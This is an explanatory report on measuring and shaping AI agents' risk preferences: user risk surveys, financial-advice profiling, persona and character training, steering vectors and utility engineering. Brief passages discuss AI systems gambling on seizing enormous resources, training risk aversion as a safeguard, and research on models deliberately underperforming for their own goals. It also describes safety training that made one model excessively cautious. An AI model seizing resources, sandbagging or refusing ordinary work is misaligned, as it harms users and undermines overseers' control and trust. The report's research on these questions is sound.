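A model overfits when it learns the noise in its data along with the real pattern, so it fits past answers well but predicts new ones badly. Clatterbuck and colleagues expect this to happen with lottery data because people's choices depend on the size of the stakes, the probabilities, whether outcomes look like gains or losses, and whether people are buying or selling the lottery. A detailed model would treat some of these effects as part of the user's personality.

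A more complicated theory of choice doesn't solve the problem. Economists haven't agreed on which theory describes people best, and the same person may buy both insurance and lottery tickets. Cumulative prospect theory has enough parameters to fit more of these patterns, but each extra parameter also makes it easier to fit noise. The questions would also be hypothetical, since a travel agent is unlikely to pay out on them, so users could answer less cautiously than they would if the payoffs were real, a difference Holt and Laury found when payoffs were large.

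Later evidence supports the preference for self-report, which has a reliability of about 0.6, compared with 0.25 for lottery tasks. But overfitting depends on the number of answers and the flexibility of the model, and a simple model fitted to hundreds of lottery choices would hardly overfit. The agent could still misjudge what the user wants, because a risk attitude measured accurately in one kind of lottery may not apply to choices about flights.

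Clatterbuck and colleagues therefore suggest starting with the 0-to-10 question about general willingness to take risks. The answer places the user in one of five classes, each with its own agent. The agent for people who answer 0 or 1 would have them arrive at the airport six hours before an international flight. People who answer 4 to 6 would arrive three hours before, and those who answer 9 or 10 only one hour.

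### Counting the errors

Suppose that answers to the general question follow a bell curve, with a mean of 5, a standard deviation of 2 and a reliability of 0.6. The developer sorts users into three classes of equal size: cautious, middle and bold. Of every 1,000 users, about 631 will land in the class that fits their true attitude, 343 one class away, and 26 in the opposite class.

A continuous scale avoids putting users in the wrong class, but almost every agent will be somewhat too cautious or too bold. The table compares four ways of setting the agent. In the three-class version, each agent matches the average true attitude of the users in its class, which is 3.7, 5.0 or 6.3. The adjusted score allows for noise by moving each answer towards the average of 5. With a reliability of 0.6, each answer moves 40% of the way, so an 8 becomes 6.8.

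| How the developer sets the agent | Typical error, reliability 0.6 | Users per 1,000 with an agent over 2 points off, reliability 0.6 | Typical error, reliability 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same agent for everyone | 1.55 | 197 | 1.00 |
| Raw score | 1.26 | 114 | 1.73 |
| Three classes | 1.12 | 74 | 0.90 |
| Adjusted score | 0.98 | 41 | 0.87 |

An agent that copies a user's raw score from a lottery task of typical reliability does worse than one that ignores the user, which supports the warning about lottery data. Sorting users into three classes also works better than copying the raw score when reliability is 0.6.

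However, the classes help only because they pull extreme scores towards the middle, and the adjusted score does this better. If the developer instead set each class's agent to the average raw score in that class, the typical error at a reliability of 0.6 would rise to 1.33, which is worse than using individual raw scores. Once reliability passes about 0.69, even individual raw scores give a smaller error than three classes.

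Another drawback of classes is that a small change in a user's answer can change the agent's behavior a lot if it crosses a boundary. In the five-class scheme, a user who answers 3 one day and 4 the next would arrive at the airport an hour later for the same flight. On a continuous scale, the same change would alter the agent's behavior only slightly.

The best argument for classes is that a developer can test three agents thoroughly and publish their track records, and users can then compare them and reject a bad match. The table leaves out these benefits because it covers only the case where everyone keeps the agent they are given.

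### Evidence from financial advice

Financial advisers already sort clients into classes. Clatterbuck and colleagues use a menu of portfolios from the investment company Charles Schwab as a model for off-the-shelf agents. The menu shows how each portfolio would have performed from 1970 to 2014.

| Portfolio | Share in stocks | Return per year | Maximum loss | Final value of $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
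| Conservative | 30% | 8.1% | 14.0% | $389,519 |
| Moderate | 60% | 9.4% | 32.3% | $676,126 |
| Aggressive | 80% | 10.0% | 44.4% | $892,028 |

By these figures, a cautious client misclassified into the moderate portfolio would have faced a maximum loss of 32% instead of 14%. A bold client in the same portfolio would have finished with about $216,000 less than in the aggressive one. At the error rates above, about 171 of every 1,000 clients would be placed one class too high and another 171 one class too low. A developer who considers unwanted losses worse than missed gains could raise the score needed for the bolder classes, but this would put more people in portfolios that are too cautious for them.

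Advisers also have to consider more than a client's attitude to risk. Portfolio Adviser's *Investor risk profiling* quotes European rules that require firms to find out about a client's knowledge, finances, ability to bear losses and objectives, as well as their risk tolerance. A guide from CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, distinguishes between the risk a client needs to take, the risk they can afford and their emotional tolerance for losses. The general question covers only willingness to take risks, so a high answer alone isn't enough reason to give someone the bold agent.

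The evidence on advisers' questionnaires is discouraging. AdviserVoice's *Client protection* (2023) cites a 2015 study that found them poor predictors of investors' behaviour, and a review from the same year that described their reliability as limited. A psychometric review from CFA Institute found that practitioners and firms designed nearly all of these questionnaires, and that few followed recognised principles of test design. Financial Planning's *The pitfalls of assessing clients risk tolerance* reports that a survey by PlanPlus, a planning-software company, also found a lack of good questionnaires, partly because regulators give little guidance. Better questions might help, but a developer can't assume that a questionnaire works just because advisers use it.

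### Learning from what users do

The most serious objection to coarse classes is that an agent in regular use will have far more data than a few survey answers. An investing agent might have years of trades. Even if a single trade had a reliability of only 0.1, the Spearman-Brown formula implies that 20 trades together would have a reliability of 0.69, and 50 would have 0.85. At that point, sorting users into three classes would discard useful information.

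Clatterbuck and colleagues accept that records of a user's past choices can be highly valid, because they show the same kind of action that the agent will take. But they worry that a record may omit the options the user rejected and the reasons for the choice. Averaging trades made during one long boom also won't reveal how the user behaves in a crash. CFA Institute's *New Vistas in Risk Profiling* goes further and calls it ill-advised to set the risk tolerance for a long-term portfolio from a client's past behaviour. A client who once sold everything in a panic, for example, might well want an agent that avoids panic selling.

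The proposal allows the agent to keep learning after the initial classification. An agent could notice that a cautious user keeps choosing short layovers, or ask whether the last one was too long. But the agent influences the evidence it learns from. If it offers only long layovers, it won't find out whether the user would accept a short one. Feedback can also reflect luck, since someone who has just missed a connection may regret a reasonable choice. Occasionally offering a slightly riskier option, and asking for feedback before the outcome is known, would reduce both problems.

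Another objection is that one person can be relaxed about airports and careful with a pension. The report proposes keeping what an agent learns within one domain, so that a user's risky investments don't lead to risky medical advice. It cites a survey of 22,000 Germans whose willingness to take risks in different domains correlated at about 0.5. If each answer had a reliability of 0.6 and the errors were independent, the correlation between the true attitudes would be 0.83, and a general risk class would be a good starting point. The actual correlation is probably lower, because people bring the same answering habits to every question. For an agent that only invests, asking about financial risk seems safer than asking the general question.

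### Training on invented people

Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, tried to train models to match the risk preferences of fictional individuals. A large language model, Qwen2.5-72B, wrote 400 short descriptions of these people, called personas. One describes Hassan, a 28-year-old software engineer in Dubai who follows the stock market and enjoys hiking in the desert.

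The researchers asked two smaller models, Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, to classify each persona as risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse. Llama classified 94.5% of the female personas as risk-averse, but 24.5% of the male ones. If attitudes followed a bell curve, the average man and woman would have to be about 2.3 standard deviations apart to produce this result. For comparison, the widest gap between regions in Falk and colleagues' survey of 76 countries was 0.46 standard deviations.

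The models also had to choose between gambles and sure amounts as each persona would, and their choices did not differ significantly by the persona's age or sex. Liu and colleagues treated this as a failure to reflect human behaviour and used the earlier classifications as training targets. They paired each persona with a statement that fitted its label, such as one about the thrill of gambling, and a statement that didn't. They then trained the models with direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred text more likely relative to the rejected text.

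To test the result, they estimated prospect-theory parameters for new personas with explicit attitudes to gains and losses. The table gives Llama's loss-aversion parameter, which should be higher for personas who are cautious about losses.

| Persona | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Bold about gains and losses | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| Bold about gains, cautious about losses | 0.53 | 0.74 |
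| Cautious about gains, bold about losses | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Cautious about gains and losses | 0.32 | 0.55 |

All four values moved in the intended direction, and the model did no worse on a general knowledge test. But every value stayed below 1, so even the most cautious persona gave losses less weight than equal gains, unlike the typical person in Pedroni and colleagues' lottery tasks. The parameter for gains barely moved. After training, it was still slightly higher for the persona who was cautious about gains and bold about losses (1.215) than for the one who was bold about both (1.213). OLMo moved in the same directions, but its loss-aversion parameter changed by at most about 0.05.

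A model invented the training personas and models supplied their labels, so none of the targets came from real people. The training may only have taught Llama to apply its own stereotypes more consistently. If Llama assumes that women are cautious, for example, a woman who enjoys risk could get an agent that is too cautious for her. Developers could use the same method with real users' answers, but they would then have to deal with measurement errors, which don't arise with invented personas.

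### Choosing among existing models

A developer could also build the menu from models that already differ in their attitudes to risk. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from Rethink Priorities, proposes choosing models by their average attitude to risk, how much that attitude varies by domain, and how sharply they switch from a gamble to a sure amount.

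Users who want a cautious agent would currently have few models to choose from. Most of the leading models tested were close to risk-neutral in realistic scenarios, though Claude Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six of the thirteen. Some models became more cautious when they decided for a person. In a game with an equal chance of winning 20 tokens or nothing, Kimi K3 valued the gamble at 9.6 tokens when playing for itself and 7.8 when playing for a human. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 valued it almost the same in both cases. Kimi K3's added caution may suit the average person, but the prompt gave no information about a particular user, so the result doesn't show that the model can adapt to one.

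A model's class can also change with the stakes. Claude Sonnet 5 valued a gamble at about 10% less than its expected payoff when that payoff was $10, and about 24% less when it was $10 million. A developer who classified it using small gambles would underestimate its caution with a user's life savings. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that choices between gambles may not predict what models do as agents, so the developer would have to test each version on the menu doing the work it is meant for.

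## Experiments that shift a model's measured dispositions

Fish and colleagues compared models that already differed in their attitudes to risk. Such comparisons show whether scores and behaviour are correlated, but a developer who plans to tune a model needs to know whether changing its score would also change its behaviour. Several teams have tested this by shifting a model's disposition. Their targets range from a mathematical formula to the votes of an imaginary citizens' assembly.

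### A risk direction inside the model

Each layer of a language model passes a long list of numbers to the next. Researchers can change the model's behaviour without retraining it by adding a second list, called a steering vector, to the first. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) derived such a vector from the choices of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google.

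The model chose between two gambles, each with some chance of paying $0, $50 or $100. The researchers kept the gamble it chose, replaced the other with a random new one, and repeated this for 3,000 choices. Gambles that the model favours stay in for many rounds, so the sequence gradually maps its preferences. The researchers then asked the model how much each gamble appealed to it, recorded its internal activity, and used regression to find the pattern of activity that best predicted the mapped preferences. They used the regression weights as the steering vector. Adding the vector should make the model seek more risk, and subtracting it should make the model more cautious.

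The vector shifted the model's choices in the intended direction on four standard gambles, such as choosing between a sure $3,000 and an 80% chance of $4,000. It also changed the model's ratings of how risky 150 activities are, including bungee jumping and cheating on an exam. A vector based on the contrast between words like "danger" and "safety" had little effect on the choices.

These results don't show that a single vector controls a general disposition, because the researchers calculated a separate vector for each layer and reported the best one, which was layer 39 for choices and layer 8 for ratings. The ratings also measure how much risk the model sees, not how much it will accept, a distinction Weber's work on DOSPERT draws for people. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, by Yamin, Tang and colleagues, describes a method that could help separate the two.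 They ask a model for its probability estimates along with its choice, then work out how much weight on each bad outcome would best explain the choice.

In the smaller Gemma 2 2B, steering changed the ratings but not the choices, because the model took the gamble every time. The example prompt in the paper lists the gamble as option A. If the gamble was always option A, a model that answered "A" to everything would produce the same result, and part of the larger model's shift could be towards the letter "A" rather than towards the gamble.

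Rewording a prompt can have similar effects to steering. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found that most models split money equally in simple allocation games. Both steering vectors and prompts that hid the social context moved their choices towards maximising the payoff.

### From $100 to astronomical stakes

Some researchers want to make AI systems risk-averse in case the systems have hostile goals. A risk-neutral system might gamble on a small chance of seizing enormous resources, but a sufficiently cautious one would prefer a modest, reliable payment for cooperating with people. Developers can't safely offer gambles of that size in training, so caution learned with small sums would have to carry over. Kristina Zhang and colleagues built the benchmark RiskAverseOOD (2026) to test whether it does. The benchmark allows training only on gambles with prizes up to $100, then tests models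 on far larger ones.

The target is a formula:

utility of x dollars = −e^(−0.01x)

An agent with this utility function values a 50% chance of $100 at $38. It values a 10% chance of $100,000 at only $10.54, and multiplying the prize by a billion would add almost nothing to that value, because utility can never rise above zero. The correct answers can be calculated, so the target contains none of the errors of a human survey.

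Before training, Qwen3-8B chose the safe option in about 2% of questions with astronomical stakes. Training on worked answers to small gambles raised this share to 70%. Direct preference optimisation raised it to 52%, and a steering vector to 39%. Performance on a general knowledge test did not fall significantly.

Zhang and colleagues describe the generalisation as partial and the results as encouraging but insufficient, because even the best models chose the risky option about a third of the time. If each choice were independent, a model that chose the safe option 70% of the time would have about a 3% chance of making ten safe choices in a row.

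The stakes in this test are very different from those in training, but the test and the training use the same layout, a short story followed by a menu of gambles. A model could therefore do well just by learning how to answer such menus.

### Removing the menu

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on four newer models and then changed the test format. In one test, the model had to say what share of a budget it would put into a gamble. The median correct share under the target formula was 13%.

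Training on worked answers made Qwen3.5-9B more cautious on the menu but less cautious with the budget. On the menu at astronomical stakes, safe choices rose from 41% to 69% of the answers researchers could interpret. The share of budget questions on which the model's answer was closest to betting everything rose from 86% to 98%.

The researchers also tried character training. They wrote a description of a risk-averse character, with statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", and gave it to a copy of the model. They then trained the original model to respond as the copy did, without seeing the description. The training prompts were open-ended situations, such as whether to accept a better-paid but less secure job, and never menus of gambles. For each of two models, the table shows the version that did best on the menu.

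| Measure | Qwen3.8-27B before | Qwen3.8-27B after | Gemma 4 31B before | Gemma 4 31B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with risk-averse statements | 53% | 97% | 51% | 99% |
| Makes the target choice on the menu | 19% | 39% | 14% | 91% |
| Bets about the target share of a budget | 11% | 86% | 8% | 0% |
| Accepts gambles the target would accept | 100% | 98% | 100% | 0% |

Gemma appears to succeed on the menu and Qwen appears nearly to fail, but the results in the other formats are the reverse. Gemma put nothing into any of the 64 budget gambles and rejected all 64 favourable gambles in the last test, so it had learned to avoid risk altogether instead of weighing it. The agreement scores can't be used to detect this difference because they are near their maximum for both models.

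Qwen may have done better on the budget prompt than on the menu prompt partly because the instructions differed. The menu prompt told models to think briefly and return only a label, while the budget prompt left them free to calculate. Qwen typically wrote about 2,450 tokens (pieces of words) before choosing a share, while Gemma wrote two. An auditor should therefore test a model with the amount of reasoning it will use in practice.

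### Dispositions that nobody meant to change

Training can also shift a model's risk score when it isn't aimed at risk. In *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024) trained Mistral 7B, a model with little earlier safety training, to be harmless, helpful and honest. The original model mostly described itself as risk-neutral. The version trained on all three qualities gave risk-averse answers 98% of the time. It also invested less in simulated scenarios, and telling it to be risk-loving did not easily reverse the change.

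The researchers then had the models read transcripts of companies' earnings calls and score how much each company would invest. The average score was 0.124 for the original model, 0.050 after training for harmlessness alone, and 0.001 after training for all three qualities. The researchers interpret this drop as excessive caution. But the model trained for all three no longer made meaningful forecasts, and a model that had lost the ability to do the task might also give scores near zero. Training for a single quality improved the forecasts.

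This shift occurred in one small model, and safety training does not inevitably cause it, since most of the leading models that Mikaelson and colleagues tested were close to risk-neutral. The score can also change without training. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi bet more cautiously on behalf of an AI when the researchers attached consequences to the outcome.

Dhoot and colleagues tested for side effects in the opposite direction, training for risk aversion and measuring other dispositions. Qwen3.8-27B's preference for smaller immediate rewards over larger later ones rose from 33% to between 68% and 78%, depending on how they described the risk-averse character. Character training itself probably caused some of this increase, since the preference also rose to 53% when they trained the same model, as a control, to play a friendly curator of minerals in a small town.

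The curator's score on a test of wealth-seeking also rose after training, from 79% to 93%, and the other three models' scores rose too. The description doesn't mention a desire for money. It seems more likely that the training changed how the models answer such questions than that an interest in fluorite made them greedy.

### A citizens' assembly played by a model

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to replace a model's whole set of preferences. They first measured these by offering models pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and requiring the answer "A" or "B". They fitted the choices with a Thurstone model, a relative of the Bradley-Terry model that gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ²:

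probability of choosing x over y = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If x has an average utility of 1.0, y has 0.4 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 73% of the time.

The researchers presented each pair in both orders because some models always picked the same letter when they had no clear preference. GPT-4o tended to pick "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to pick "B". Averaging over the two orders gives such a model a score of 50%, which correctly indicates indifference. But the average can't show whether a model with a slight leaning would choose a neutral answer if offered one, as GPT-4o did in Khan and colleagues' survey when the scale had a midpoint.

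The researchers took the new preferences from a simulated citizens' assembly. A real assembly is a randomly selected group of people who discuss a public question. Llama 3.3 70B simulated the citizens, using profiles based on American census data, and six of them voted on each question. The researchers then trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to choose each option as often as the simulated citizens had. Its agreement with the majority of simulated citizens rose from 73.2% to 90.6% on questions held back from training.

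The result shows that training can move a model's choices close to a target, but it is doubtful that this target matches public opinion. The prompt told simulated Democrats not to assume far-left views and simulated Republicans not to assume moderate ones, which probably moved the votes to the right. The procedure also had no discussion stage, and six votes are a noisy sample. If 60% of all possible citizens favoured an option, six of them would produce a majority for it only 54% of the time, a tie 28% of the time and a majority against it 18% of the time.

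The accuracy figure is also limited evidence of generalisation, because the researchers built all 12,746 questions from the same 373 outcomes. Each outcome appeared in about 55 training questions on average, so the model could answer most of the held-back questions by learning roughly how the assembly ranked each outcome.

Evidence about other behaviour is thin. The researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, and checked how often the model named the option with its highest fitted utility. It did so 36.6% of the time before training and 30.0% after. They conclude that the model mostly still used its utilities, but most of its answers did not name the highest-utility option, either before or after training. They also report less political bias, judged by the model's position among American politicians. Llama 3.3 70B also simulated the politicians, so any mistakes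 it makes about American politics could affect both the training target and the test.

### Preferences and effort

A test of whether a model's behaviour has shifted should include its work as well as its further choices. Slama and colleagues studied models that had not been told to act on their preferences, to find out whether a model might deliberately underperform for the sake of its own goals. This could happen only if the model's preferences affected its work. The models' rankings of organisations predicted the advice they gave far better than the effort they put in.

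A developer who changed such a ranking could reasonably expect the model's advice to change, but not its level of effort. The assembly-trained model might recommend different policies and still write code or summarise documents exactly as before. Predictions may work better between similar activities. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* found that choices in one strategic game helped predict choices in another.

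### Training on a target that contains an artifact

Suppose a developer wants a model to be as loyal as the people of some country. Their true average is 3.0 on a scale from 1 to 5, but they also tend to agree with any statement, which adds 0.6 to each answer. The questionnaire has no reverse-keyed items, so their published score is 3.6. The developer trains a model until it scores 3.6 as well. Two equations describe the answers:

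score on ordinary items = loyalty + habit of agreeing

score on reversed items, after recoding = loyalty − habit of agreeing

Training on ordinary items controls only the sum of loyalty and agreement. Models with very different dispositions can therefore reach the target.

| | Loyalty | Habit of agreeing | Ordinary items | Reversed items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.0 | 0.6 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Model A | 3.0 | 0.6 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
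| Model B | 3.6 | 0.0 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Model C | 2.6 | 1.0 | 3.6 | 1.6 |

Models A, B and C all have a training error of zero. Model A is as loyal as the people and has their habit of agreeing, so it might also agree with a user's false statements. Model B has extra loyalty in place of that habit. Model C is less loyal than the people and makes up the difference by agreeing more.

Reversed items that the developer kept out of training would tell them apart. The artifact makes Model A's scores differ by 1.2 points between the two formats, even though the model matches the people on both. Averaging the scores from the two formats recovers each model's true loyalty. A second questionnaire made up only of statements to agree with would not reveal the problem.

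A forced choice causes a different error. Return to the imaginary population in which half the people always spare the young in a car accident and the other half think age shouldn't count, so that 75% of their forced choices spare the young. Mazeika and colleagues' training method minimises

loss = −p × log(P) − (1 − p) × log(1 − P)

where p is the share of people who chose an option and P is the model's probability of choosing it. The loss is lowest when P equals p. A perfectly trained model will therefore spare the young 75% of the time and the old 25% of the time, although nobody in this population prefers to spare the old.

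If the developer now adds the option of ignoring age, half the people will choose it. The training data contain no information about how often the model should choose it. If the model keeps choosing between young and old at the same rates, its answers will differ from the people's in half of all cases, even though it scored perfectly on the original test.

The held-out measure also has to resemble the model's intended use. Lotteries would be a poor check on a model that gives personal advice, since Fish and colleagues found that they did not predict how risky a model's advice was. And the developer can't use the held-out measure to choose between versions of the model, because the measure would then be part of what the model is optimized for. Dhoot and colleagues avoided this by using the menu to select the best of twelve versions before they ran the budget test.
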